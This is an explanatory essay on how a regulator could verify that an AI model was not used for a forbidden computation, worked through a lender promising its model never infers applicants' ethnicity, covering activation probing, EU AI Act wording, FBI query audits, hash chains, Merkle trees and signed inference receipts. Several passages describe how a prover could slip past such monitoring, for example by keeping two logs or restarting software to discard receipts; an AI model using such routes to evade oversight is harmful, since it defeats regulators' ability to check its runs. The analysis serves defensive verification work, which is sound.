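# Verifying that an AI system did not perform a prohibited computation

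## What it takes to show that something was not computed

Verification of AI computation means checking what an AI system ran without relying on the word of whoever ran it. The field takes two roles from computer security. A *prover* runs the system and makes a claim about it, and a *verifier* checks the claim and takes nothing on trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces the terms to a 1985 paper and uses them for states that promise one another restraint in AI development. Many claims are positive, for instance that a specific model produced a given answer. Negative claims, that some computation never happened, are harder to verify. They also arise outside arms control, wherever an organisation has promised not to find something out.

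Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess mortgage applications, and another company hosts the model on its own machines. The lender makes two promises to its regulator. The *query promise* is that nobody submitted an application to any model other than the approved one, and nobody asked any model for an applicant's ethnicity. The *inference promise* is that the approved model did not infer ethnicity in reaching its assessment. The lender and the hosting company together are the prover, and the regulator is the verifier.

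This simplifies real lending somewhat. Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England staff writing in their own name, point out in their study of mortgage decisions, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), that language models usually do worse than established credit models on tabular data, and that researchers mostly want them for extracting facts from free text. But developers are already building mortgage agents, and the worry about ethnicity is practical. *MortarBench* (2026), a test suite for such agents, includes an experiment that inserts a deposit from a named person or company into a bank statement and asks which deposits could be of foreign origin. Models flagged non-English names far more often than English ones. The average gap was 58.3% before the developers added their own agent framework and 33.1% after.

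### What happens in a model run

A language model is a large set of numbers, called *weights*, that are set during training. To process an application, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its own weights and passes the result to the next. One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*, which produces a score for every token that could come next. For a longer answer, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. Tripathy and Buckmann's main test model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, has 12 billion weights and 48 layers.

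Engineers call this kind of run "inference", but in the lender's inference promise, the word has its ordinary meaning of a conclusion drawn from data.

### Why no single measurement shows an absence

From outside, a permitted run and a prohibited one look much the same. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving what a hosted model did, starts from the fact that a client cannot see what runs behind the service, which might be a smaller model, a compressed copy or a stored answer to somebody else's request. Measuring the chips directly does not settle the matter either. For large training runs, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that prohibited and permitted work both consist of basic arithmetic. As a remedy, it describes classifying a large share of the chips' time as something other than a violation.

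Some of that classifying can rule out computations from the start. If a group of chips has only slow links to the outside, it cannot have taken part in a huge training run spread over many machines, whatever else it was doing. This does not help the lender's regulator, because a query about one applicant fits on one machine. Such a query also takes very little computation. By a common rule of thumb, reading text takes two arithmetic operations per weight per token. A model with 12 billion weights would therefore need 1.2 × 10¹³ operations to read an application of 500 tokens, which takes 0.03 seconds on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the regulator cannot account for a thousandth of that chip's day, some 86 seconds, the chip could have run about 2,900 forbidden queries in that time.

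Even a flawless proof about one run does not show that no other computation took place. *FlashProve-Next* states explicitly that its proof establishes possession of a compliant trace (a full record of a permitted computation that yields the visible answer), not which chip executed what. *FlashProve-Next* accepts this limit because producing a compliant trace afterwards costs at least as much as honest service, so a cheating provider saves nothing. That argument works against a provider who wants to cut costs, but a lender who wants to know applicants' ethnicity would willingly pay for both the honest run and a second run to infer it.

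### A negative proof from three positive ones

The way out is to prove a good deal about what did happen. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, took this route for training runs. In his design, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, which an inspector can partly repeat to see whether it really leads to those snapshots. Governments follow chips through the supply chain so that nobody can build up an untracked stock. Carried over to the lender, the three parts are these:

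1. Every run that goes through the declared system leaves an entry in a log, and nobody can later alter or remove it.
2. Each entry is true: the model, the input and the output it names are the ones that ran.
3. Nothing ran off the record, whether as an extra job on the same chips or on machines the verifier has never heard of.

If all three hold, the log contains every run, and the verifier can search it for prohibited ones. Baker and colleagues list this last check separately, since a prover may honestly declare a violation and hope that nobody notices. The lender's log could contain a plainly worded request for an applicant's ethnicity among millions of other lines.

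None of the parts is much use alone. For example, an entry for one loan assessment amounts to a claim that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, describes how a verifier can test such a claim by running *f* on *x* again. However, chips process several requests together in a batch, and he notes that a prover can add an element without reporting it. A true entry for the loan assessment would therefore pass the test even if an ethnicity query ran in the same batch.

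Most schemes for securing the three parts rely on two cryptographic tools. A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. Gemma's weights, at two bytes each, fill 24 gigabytes, and the widely used hash function SHA-256 reduces them to 32 bytes. The hosting company can give the regulator that string on the first day, keep the weights to itself, and later show that the file has not changed. A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret number, the private key. Only the holder can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing a private key into an enclosure around each AI chip,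 which would erase the key if anyone broke in. The hardware would sign receipts for its work, which together would support a claim about what the chips did not do.

A company can sign a false log entry as easily as a true one, so a signature does not show that the entry is true. A hash of the approved weights also does not show that those weights ran. For that, the verifier needs attestation, a statement signed by hardware about which software was loaded on it.

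Baker and colleagues warn that a prover who means to cheat will pick the gap where detection is least likely, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If the regulator would catch a falsified entry 99 times in 100 but an off-the-record run only 20 times in 100, a cheating prover would choose the off-the-record run. In the lender's case, the weakest part is almost certainly the third. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and they expect that small deployments could go undetected within a power meter's margin of error. Guessing ethnicity may not need a data centre. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, trained small models that do it from names on local hardware, more accurately than the standard statistical method. Shavit rejects policing personal computers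 as unacceptable, which seems right, but without it a promise about "any other model" can at best be verified for the machines that the verifier is allowed to watch.

### The covert adversary

The strength of evidence a verifier needs depends on how it expects the other party to cheat. Cryptographers traditionally considered two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, while a malicious one may do anything. Guarding only against semi-honest adversaries gives weak assurance, and guarding against malicious ones tends to be very inefficient. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a third kind between these two. A *covert adversary* will break any rule, but only when it is unlikely to be caught. They had in mind firms, politicians and institutions that could not tolerate the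 embarrassment of being caught.

Their definition requires a protocol to detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In their basic construction, one party sends two encrypted copies of a computation, and the other picks one at random to open and inspect. If one copy has been doctored, the inspection finds it half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε is 9/10. The probability is conditional on an attempt to cheat, because a party that cheats in only one run in 100 can be caught in at most one run in 100. A party can still cheat successfully, but the risk of being caught is meant to deter it from trying.

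Shavit and Cankaya both assume this kind of prover, and a lender that could lose its licence is a natural example. If each forbidden query has an independent 0.1% chance of being discovered, a thousand queries carry a 63% risk of exposure and five thousand carry a risk above 99%. That should deter a lender that wants to know the ethnicity of every borrower in its loan book, but an employee who is curious about one applicant runs a risk of only 0.1%.

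Deterrence does not work for the inference promise, because the lender can break it unknowingly, just by running the approved model on an honestly logged application. Even with all three parts of the negative proof, the regulator would still lack a fourth, which is knowledge of what the model computes internally.

### Four stages of an inference

Part of the difficulty is that "the model inferred ethnicity" can mean several things. An inference may be said to exist at any of four stages:

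1. The information is in the input, so that someone could work it out from there.
2. The model encodes it in its activations.
3. It affects the output, here the assessment.
4. The model states it.

Deleting the ethnicity field from a loan application form does little to remove information about ethnicity, because a model can often infer it from the applicant's name. Dasanaike asked general-purpose models to classify people by name and county, with no training examples. On 10,000 Florida voters, drawn equally from four groups, Gemini 3 Flash matched the voters' own description in 83.8% of cases, compared with 68.2% for the standard method, which combines surnames with census data. Sampling the groups equally put the standard method at a disadvantage, because it did well on White and Hispanic voters but classified fewer than half of the Black and Asian voters correctly. Without the county,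 Gemini's accuracy fell by one percentage point. Dasanaike asked the models directly for ethnicity, so the result does not show that a model assessing a loan would infer it unasked.

Tripathy and Buckmann wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical within each pair except for a name associated with Black or with White Americans, and had Gemma approve or deny each one. Approval rates for the two groups were 27.13% and 27.27%, a difference well within chance. They then took the difference in activations between the two applications in each pair and averaged it over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 at the end. The activations therefore carried something correlated with the race of the names throughout the model, even though its approvals looked even-handed.

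Finding information in a model's activations does not by itself show that the model uses it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read it from activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) used artificial tasks to show that a probe can recover a property with high accuracy even when the task does not require it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) draws a related philosophical distinction between an internal state carrying information about something and the system being able to exploit that information. Evidence that a system can exploit information still does not establish that it does.

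To find out whether Gemma could respond to this signal, Tripathy and Buckmann added the average difference back into the activations, multiplied by up to 40. They took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and pushed the activations towards the pattern for Black-associated names. In layers 18 to 24, at full strength, nearly every approval turned into a denial, while pushes in any direction turned few denials into approvals. The model evidently can respond to the signal, but the natural difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations. Multiplying it by 40 brings it to about 40%, far more than occurs in an ordinary run. As a control, they repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group and got far fewer reversals, but those differences were smaller to begin with and would be expected to have less effect. A second model, Qwen2.5, reacted mainly in the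 opposite racial direction, and a third, Llama-3.1, gave no reliable reversals.

The matching approval rates do not quite settle the third stage either. The two decisions differed in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 in favour of the White-associated name and 10 in favour of the other, so the differences nearly cancel out on average. But for those 22 imaginary applicants, changing the name changed the decision, and we cannot tell from the totals whether this was because of race or some incidental feature of the spelling.

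An attribute can also affect a model's decision without appearing in its written reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for such attributes in hiring, loan approval and university admissions. It identified attributes that changed a model's decisions by a statistically significant amount, then discarded those that the model mentioned in its reasoning. Some attributes remained in the hiring task, and a regulator who read only the reasoning would have missed them.

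Whether Gemma would satisfy the lender's promise about inference depends on which stage the promise covers. Gemma wrote nothing about race and its approvals showed no racial gap, but its activations differed with the race associated with the name in nearly every layer. A promise that the model "did not infer ethnicity" covers the written output and the approvals, and may or may not cover the activations.

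## Wording the prohibition so that it can be checked

The wording of a promise determines what evidence could show that someone kept it. Rules about the use of AI systems generally forbid a listed input, a subject, a purpose or a conclusion. The lender's query promise covers a listed input (the applications) and a subject (ethnicity), while its inference promise forbids a conclusion.

It also matters who can see the evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a classification of ways to govern models in use, points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and that the user is usually a third party. The lender's staff know why they ran a query, the hosting company can see the query's text and the model's activations, and the regulator sees only what the lender and the hosting company hand over.

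### A listed input

The easiest rule to check lists each forbidden input, for example "nobody may submit these 40,000 applications to any model but the approved one". The verifier compares the input of every logged run with the list. It doesn't have to read the applications, because the hosting company can log a hash of each input and the verifier can compare hashes.

Comparing hashes only catches exact copies, since an extra space changes the hash. The rule works better if the company hashes individual fields, such as the applicant's name. But short fields are easy to guess. A chip that computes a billion hashes a second can try ten million names in a hundredth of a second, so a regulator who holds plain hashes of names can easily recover the names.

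### A subject

A rule such as "no queries about nerve agents" forbids queries by their meaning, so somebody has to read each one and judge whether it breaks the rule. A question about how certain insecticides act on the nervous system is chemically close to one about nerve agents, and two honest readers may classify it differently. A user can also split a forbidden question into several that look harmless, so the reader needs to see the whole conversation. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

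People make errors even when they apply a category that the law defines. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The FBI may search what it receives, but stricter rules apply when a search term identifies a "U.S. person", broadly a citizen or permanent resident. FBI staff label each search accordingly, and lawyers at the Department of Justice (DOJ) check samples of the labels. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025), which supervises the programme, reported error rates of 5.7%, 2.3% and 7.5% in three successive sets of reviews, though one field office accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors in the last set. Some of these errors are harmless because they give foreigners extra protection. The more serious ones label a search about a U.S. person as foreign. In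 the year from April 2024, the lawyers found 66 of these, or 0.6% of the foreign-labelled searches they checked. One user who relied on outdated guidance made 37 of them.

One way to make a rule against queries about nerve agents checkable is to define it by a specific classifier, as in "no query that version 3 of this classifier scores above 0.9". The verifier can then recompute the score of every logged query, and both sides will get the same answer. But the rule then forbids whatever the classifier flags, so it may allow some queries about nerve agents and forbid some about insecticides.

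### A purpose

Suppose someone asks a model to summarise all the messages a person sent last week. The input, the weights and the summary could be identical whether the request came from that person's assistant or from someone spying on them. Even with a perfect record of the run, a verifier could not tell whether it broke a rule against surveillance, because that depends on what people intend and what they later do with the summary.

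The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits give a similar case. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, except purely for their personal training, and then only if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work does not stop the call centre from tracking its customers' emotions. The same software could do all three jobs. The training exception is workable because it partly replaces a purpose with something an inspector can check, namely who receives the results.

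The FBI's rules also depend on purpose, since a search must be intended to retrieve foreign intelligence. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes a search system in which users select their purpose, and which blocks the search if they select "evidence of a crime only". This stops people who have misunderstood the rule, but it relies on the purpose they declare. In one case, a user searched for spam to mark it as reviewed. The lawyers counted this as a violation because nobody expects to find foreign intelligence in spam. Amended rules that the court approved in September 2024 would have allowed the same search.

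Since late 2021, the FBI has also required staff to write down, in their own words, the facts that justify each search about a U.S. person. Without a note, they may not remember their reasons when an auditor asks weeks or months later. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year from April 2024. The Inspector General thinks the written reasons probably contributed, but the FBI made many changes in those years and nobody can separate their effects. A written reason is evidence of what a person said at the time, which makes a later lie harder to sustain. That is useful against a prover who fears exposure, but it does not reveal an intention the person left out.

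### A conclusion: what the EU AI Act means by "infer"

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that categorise individual people by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophy, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or typing rhythm. Article 5(1)(g) exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check that training data represent all groups.

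The text of the emotion ban does not mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use such data, for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The ban therefore covers software that infers a person's mood from how they type, but not software that assesses the tone of a written text.

The Commission considers both identifying and inferring an emotion to be covered. A system *identifies* an emotion when it compares a face or voice directly with an emotion that somebody has programmed into it. It *infers* one when it deduces the emotion through its own analysis, as a machine learning system does when it has learned from data how to detect emotions. Concluding that someone is happy is emotion recognition, but observing that they are smiling is not. A system can meet this definition without reporting its conclusion to anyone.

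A company might use a general-purpose model to transcribe its meetings. The model processes employees' voices, and its activations may well register that one of them is angry, although the transcript contains only words. This could count as inferring emotions under the definition of "infer" alone. But the ban covers systems used "to infer emotions", and the Commission treats a system's aim as decisive in a comparable case. Systems that look for aggressive behaviour in a football crowd will sometimes also infer the emotions of the security staff, who are at work. The Commission accepts that this is not completely avoidable and places such systems outside the ban because their primary objective is not to assess employees. Companies that use them must still make sure that employees are not harmed as a result. By analogy, the transcription model is probably outside the ban too.

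The position of the company that sells the model is less certain. The Commission adds, in a footnote to the condition that a system must "infer emotions", that the ability to infer them may be enough when a system goes on the market. Read literally, this would cover every general model that can process a voice, which seems much too broad for a ban that concerns workplaces and schools. Courts are free to disagree with the Commission on any of this. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that Article 5 calls for a case-by-case assessment.

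The ban on biometric categorisation also depends on the objective. One of the Commission's examples of a prohibited product is a system that "claims to be capable of deducing an individual's race from their voice". To show a violation, an inspector would look at marketing material, contracts, settings and outputs, and would have little reason to examine activations. A provider could not clear itself by handing over activations.

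Neither ban covers the lender, because a name typed into a form is not biometric data. The Act's ban on social scoring comes closer to covering it. The Commission's examples include a private credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who should get a housing loan. For this ban to apply, the unfavourable treatment must result from the score. If the authorities investigate, companies must show that their practice is legitimate, including what types of data they used. But the ban still governs how people are treated, so a lender that promises its model will not infer ethnicity at all promises more than these three bans require.

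### Inferred, but without effect

The lender could word its promise in two ways that sound alike: "ethnicity did not affect the assessment" and "the model never inferred ethnicity". Computer scientists call the property in the first version *noninterference*. Write the model's decision as *f*(*x*, *a*), where *a* is the attribute and *x* is everything else in the application. Noninterference holds if

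*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′)

for every *x* and every pair of values *a* and *a*′. In words, changing only the attribute never changes the output. If the model picks its answers partly at random, the probabilities have to stay the same.

A program can satisfy this requirement and still infer ethnicity. Suppose it guesses each applicant's ethnicity from their name and stores the guess, then ignores it and approves every loan of up to four times the applicant's income. Changing the name never changes the decision, so ethnicity has no effect on it, but anyone who can read the program's memory can see the guessed ethnicity of every applicant.

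The reverse is also possible. A program that rejects every applicant whose name is longer than 20 characters does not represent ethnicity, but changing the name can change its decision. If long names are more common in one ethnic group, that group will have a lower approval rate. A lender could therefore keep either promise while breaking the other.

The two promises also require different access. To test noninterference, the regulator only needs to submit pairs of applications to the approved model and compare the answers. The form has no field for ethnicity, so in practice the regulator would change the name, which may also suggest age or social class. Tripathy and Buckmann's 1,500 pairs are a test of this kind, and the 22 changed decisions mean that Gemma does not satisfy noninterference with respect to names.

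Even if none of the 1,500 decisions had changed, the regulator could only have said with 95% confidence that the true rate of changed decisions was below about 0.2% for pairs like those in the test. In a million applications, that still allows up to about 2,000 decisions that depend on the name. Ruling these out would take formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible input.

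To check that the model never inferred ethnicity, the regulator needs the activations, which only the hosting company can supply. The regulator cannot treat the activations as part of the output and run the same test, because any two different names produce different activations from the first layer onwards. Every model that reads names would fail, whether or not it infers anything about ethnicity. The promise has to specify what counts as an inference, for instance that a particular kind of probe can recover ethnicity from a particular layer more than 60% of the time. As with the nerve agents, the lender's promise would then be about what a measuring instrument detects.

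### A search that nobody recorded as a query

All these rules also depend on what counts as a query or a run, and the FBI's experience shows how much can go unrecorded if the definition is unclear. Since Congress tightened the rules for Section 702 in April 2024, an FBI lawyer or supervisor has had to approve nearly every search about a U.S. person in advance, and the DOJ has had to audit each one within 180 days.

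The FBI's main search system also had an "advanced filter function". A user could pick a case file, or a phone number or email address under surveillance, then choose from a list of the people who had been in contact with it and read their communications. The system classified this as filtering and was not set up to record each use.

DOJ lawyers learned of the filter around August 2024. They watched FBI staff use it, consulted the FBI's technical and legal experts, and concluded that choosing a person from the list was a query under the law. By then they had no historical data to check whether each use had been lawful. They estimated that if the original search complied with the rules, most of the filtered searches probably did too, but not necessarily all.

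The Inspector General reports that 8,962 of 9,089 searches about U.S. persons (98.6%) complied with the rules in the year after April 2024, but this counts only searches that FBI staff had labelled as being about U.S. persons. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for requiring warrants, notes that the filter remained available until early 2025. The official totals of 5,518 searches for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025 are therefore incomplete, and users of the filter probably also skipped the lawyer's approval and the written reasons. The article favors warrants on other grounds too, but the Inspector General's account supports it on this point. The DOJ's estimate may be right, but nobody can check it without records.

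The auditors could not have found the problem by reading the logs more carefully, because the filter left no trace in them. They have no direct access to the search systems and work from logs that the FBI sends them every week. They have periodically discovered functions that break the rules by watching FBI staff at work during visits and training sessions. The difficulty also extended beyond this filter. According to The American Prospect (2026), which cites the *New York Times*, the court renewed the programme in March 2026 but objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process messages.

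The lender could run into the same problem without intending to. Suppose its software has a button marked "show similar applicants", which uses a model to compare names and addresses. An employee who clicks it has not asked any model for an applicant's ethnicity, but may get a list of people who nearly all share one. If the promise covers "queries", the lender can argue that this was only a sorting tool. Its case is much weaker if the promise covers every model run whose input contains data from an application. Software can also record such runs without determining what the employee was asking.

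## Keeping a tamper-evident log of every model run

Even if the hosting company's software records every model run, the record sits on the company's own machines, and the company may later want to alter it. According to a draft at the IETF, the body that publishes technical standards for the internet, audit logs in general have this weakness because whoever operates the system can change them. A *tamper-evident log* lets an outsider detect a changed entry, though it does not prevent the change.

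### Hash chains

The simplest design is a *hash chain*. The company hashes the first entry, joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together, then joins the result to the third entry, and so on. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ).

Each hash depends on every entry before it. If the company deletes entry 500, every hash from that point on comes out different.

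A hash-chained log reveals tampering only if somebody outside the company holds a recent hash. Otherwise the company can delete entry 500, recompute the rest of the chain and present it as the original. If the company sends the regulator the latest hash every evening, it can rewrite today's entries undetected until this evening, but not yesterday's. Sending a hash every minute takes 46 kilobytes a day and reduces the time for undetected changes to a minute.

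The drawback of a chain is that to check a single old entry, the regulator has to recompute every hash from there to the end. Say the lender's log has 2²⁰ entries (1,048,576), a year's worth at about 2,900 runs a day. An entry picked at random has about half a million others after it on average. Even if the chain links 32-byte hashes of the entries instead of their full text, the lender has to send about 17 megabytes to prove that one entry is in the log.

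### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree* reduces this to 640 bytes. The company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the *root*, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) set out the exact rules in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and note that their tree is essentially one that Crosby and Wallach proposed in a 2009 paper on tamper-evident logging.

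In a log of four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the next level holds H(*a* ‖ *b*) and H(*c* ‖ *d*), and the root is the hash of those two. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company sends the regulator the entry and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*). The regulator hashes the entry to get *c*, computes H(*c* ‖ *d*), hashes H(*a* ‖ *b*) together with that result, and compares the outcome with the root it already holds. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

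Laurie and colleagues put one byte in front of the data when hashing a log entry and a different byte when hashing a pair of hashes. Without this difference, somebody could pass off two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.

A *consistency proof* shows that today's log begins with exactly yesterday's entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has six today. The company sends one hash, computed from entries five and six. The regulator combines it with yesterday's root and should get today's root. If the company had altered or dropped any of the first four entries, it could not feasibly find a hash that passes this check. Logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes, up to 21 (672 bytes) for 2²⁰ entries.

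The company could still keep two logs, showing the regulator one without the ethnicity queries and the lender's auditors one with them. Each log would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues concede that showing different clients different versions of a log can get around their checks, and they leave the remedy to other work. The obvious remedy for the lender is to have the company publish each root publicly, or to have the regulator and the auditors compare the roots they have received.

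### Proving that an entry is absent

The regulator may want to confirm that the log does not contain a particular entry, such as one showing that a specific application was sent to an unapproved model. Ordering entries by time doesn't help with this, because such an entry could be anywhere in the log.

A second tree, with the same entries sorted by the hash of their input, lets the company give a short proof that no entry has a particular input. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (alinush, 2023) illustrates this with small numbers. To show that 8 is absent, the company proves that 7 and 9 are in the tree and adjacent, which leaves no room for 8. This *non-membership proof* consists of the two neighbours and an inclusion proof for each. In a tree with 2²⁰ entries, the two inclusion proofs total 1,280 bytes.

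The proof is valid only if the company sorted the entries. A dishonest company could put 7 and 9 side by side and hide 8 somewhere else in the tree. It could then prove to one person that 8 is absent and to another that it is present.

A *sparse Merkle tree* has a place for every possible output of the hash function, and nearly all of these places are empty. An entry's own hash determines its place, so the company cannot choose where to put it. To prove an entry absent, the company shows that its place is empty. The full tree would be far too large to store, but software can skip the empty branches because their hashes are known in advance. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016), in *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees*, report generating proofs of presence or absence in under four milliseconds.

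For a log of the lender's size, the regulator could do without either of these short proofs. A full list of 2²⁰ hashes takes up 34 megabytes, so the regulator can ask for the list, check that it matches the root and search it. Short proofs are worth the trouble when the log is much larger, or when an applicant is checking it on a phone.

All these methods compare hashes, so they find only exact copies of an input and cannot rule out that someone asked about ethnicity in different words.

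### What an entry has to contain

An entry is only useful later if it identifies the run precisely enough for somebody to check it. For a language model, that takes at least six things:

- **The model.** A hash of the weights identifies the files. It should come with the settings that affect the arithmetic, such as the number format, because the same files can run at different precisions and give different answers.
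- **The input.** This means all the text that the model received, including standing instructions from the lender and any documents that the software added. If the log holds only what the employee typed, the lender can put "estimate the applicant's ethnicity" in the standing instructions and leave no trace.
- **The output.** It should be complete, including any reasoning that the software hides from the user.
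- **The sampling seed.** Models usually pick each token partly at random. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random choices, and without it an honest repeat of the run may give a different answer.
- **The batch size.** The number of requests that the chip processed together can affect rounding, so an exact repeat needs it.
- **The time.** A company can set its own clock to whatever it likes, but an entry under Tuesday's root must have existed by the time the regulator received that root.

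A reference to the previous run in the same conversation also helps to catch forbidden questions that a user has split up.

The log needs little storage. An application of 500 tokens is about 2,000 characters, so an entry that includes the output and other fields might take 3 kilobytes, and a year of entries about 3 gigabytes.

Deciding who may hold the text is harder. The company can keep the text and put only hashes in the log, but a short text, like a name, is easy to guess from its hash. The usual solution is to attach a long random number to each text before hashing it. The regulator then learns nothing from the hash until the company reveals both the text and the number. If the company says it has lost them, the regulator knows that an entry existed but can't check what it contained. The lender's promise should therefore treat a missing text as a breach, because otherwise losing the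 text would be the easiest way to hide a forbidden query.

### Two receipt formats

Several groups proposed standard formats for such entries in 2026. The most detailed for single runs is *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026). The draft, submitted to the IETF and dated 5 July, is a work in progress, as all such drafts are. After each request, the software that runs the model signs a *receipt*, usually smaller than a kilobyte. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor isolated from the machine's owner, and hardware signatures can tie the signing key to that software.

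An AIR receipt contains hashes of the model files, the request and the response, along with the time, an identifier and a sequence number. It has no field for the batch size or the sampling seed. Tsyrulnikov may add the seed in a later version but expects it to be of limited use, because he thinks the chips that serve models in production do not reproduce their results bit for bit. Cankaya's method of checking a run by repeating it requires bit-for-bit reproduction, so the two disagree about what a log entry can be used for.

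Tsyrulnikov acknowledges several limits of the receipt. The two hashes identify the request and response the software signed for, but they do not show that the model produced that response from that request. The receipt covers the main processor but not the graphics chip, where most of a large model's computation would normally run. The hardware usually attests the software at startup, so even a receipt that passes every check does not establish that a particular run took place at a particular time.

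A set of receipts may also be incomplete. The running number should go up by one with each receipt, so a gap suggests a missing receipt. But the number resets whenever the software restarts. If the company restarts the software, answers 50 ethnicity queries, restarts it again and throws away all 50 receipts, the remaining numbers have no gap.

The other format, TRACE, has more industry support. OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing software, announced on 25 August that it was contributing TRACE to the Linux Foundation, with AMD, Intel and Microsoft among the collaborators. *TRACE v0.1* is a developer preview, and its format may still change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes TRACE as a combination of existing standards, including the one AIR uses for its signed claims.

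TRACE is mainly about *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. A TRACE record covers which software ran, which policies governed it, how the data had been classified, and which tools the agent called. OPAQUE's announcement does not mention hashes of each input and output, or a seed. For the lender, a TRACE record could show that a filter against ethnicity queries was on, while an AIR receipt could show that the model received a certain text. TRACE does not show that the filter works correctly or that the data had the right label. OPAQUE's chief executive says it can prove what agents "actually did", which seems too strong, because a signed record can only cover what the recording software observed.

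Both formats can be used with a public log run by a third party, through a standard called SCITT. The log gives each receipt an independent date and protects it from later deletion. Tsyrulnikov points out that such a log cannot detect a receipt that nobody submitted, and the same must be true of TRACE.

Other drafts fill some of the gaps. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for an agent's whole session, including its messages, tool calls and reasoning, which would be more useful for a later search than a set of hashes. *AI Attestation Receipts* (IETF, 2026) includes a warning that applies to any signed receipt: a public key that comes with the receipt can show that nobody changed it after signing, but not who signed it. To check who signed it, the verifier has to get the key from somewhere else.

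### Entries that nobody wrote

The proofs so far can make the regulator practically certain that nobody removed an entry from a Merkle tree, but they reveal nothing about a run that nobody logged. The FBI's search records, for example, omitted uses of its filter function. If the FBI had kept those records in a Merkle tree, every consistency proof would have passed despite the omission.

Certificate Transparency addresses this problem by giving issuers a reason to log their certificates. A certificate is useless unless browsers accept it, and Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log.

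The lender's regulator can apply this idea to loan decisions by declaring a decision invalid unless it comes with a receipt and an inclusion proof. Rejected applicants would have a strong reason to ask for theirs. But this forces the lender to log only the runs it wants to rely on openly. An employee who asks a model for an applicant's ethnicity can read the answer on the screen and use it without a receipt.

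Tsyrulnikov lists other ways to make a set of receipts complete, such as mandatory submission, counters that never go backwards, and a summary of each session. Unless hardware enforces them, they all depend on software or people that the company controls. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern models in use and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but he warns that this readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates. Evidence of unlogged runs has to come from outside the log, for instance from the chips.

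### Searching the log for a meaning

Even if the log is complete, the regulator still has to find the forbidden queries in it. A query about ethnicity can take many forms, from "what is this applicant's background?" to a request to sort surnames by language. If the log has a million entries, the regulator will need a classifier to screen them first.

If the classifier catches 95% of queries about ethnicity, and the log contains exactly one, there is a 5% chance that the classifier misses it. If the regulator thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of one such query, a search that finds nothing lowers this to about 0.6%. The Merkle tree behind the log lets the regulator be nearly certain about deletions, but whether anybody asked about ethnicity can only be determined as reliably as the classifier allows.

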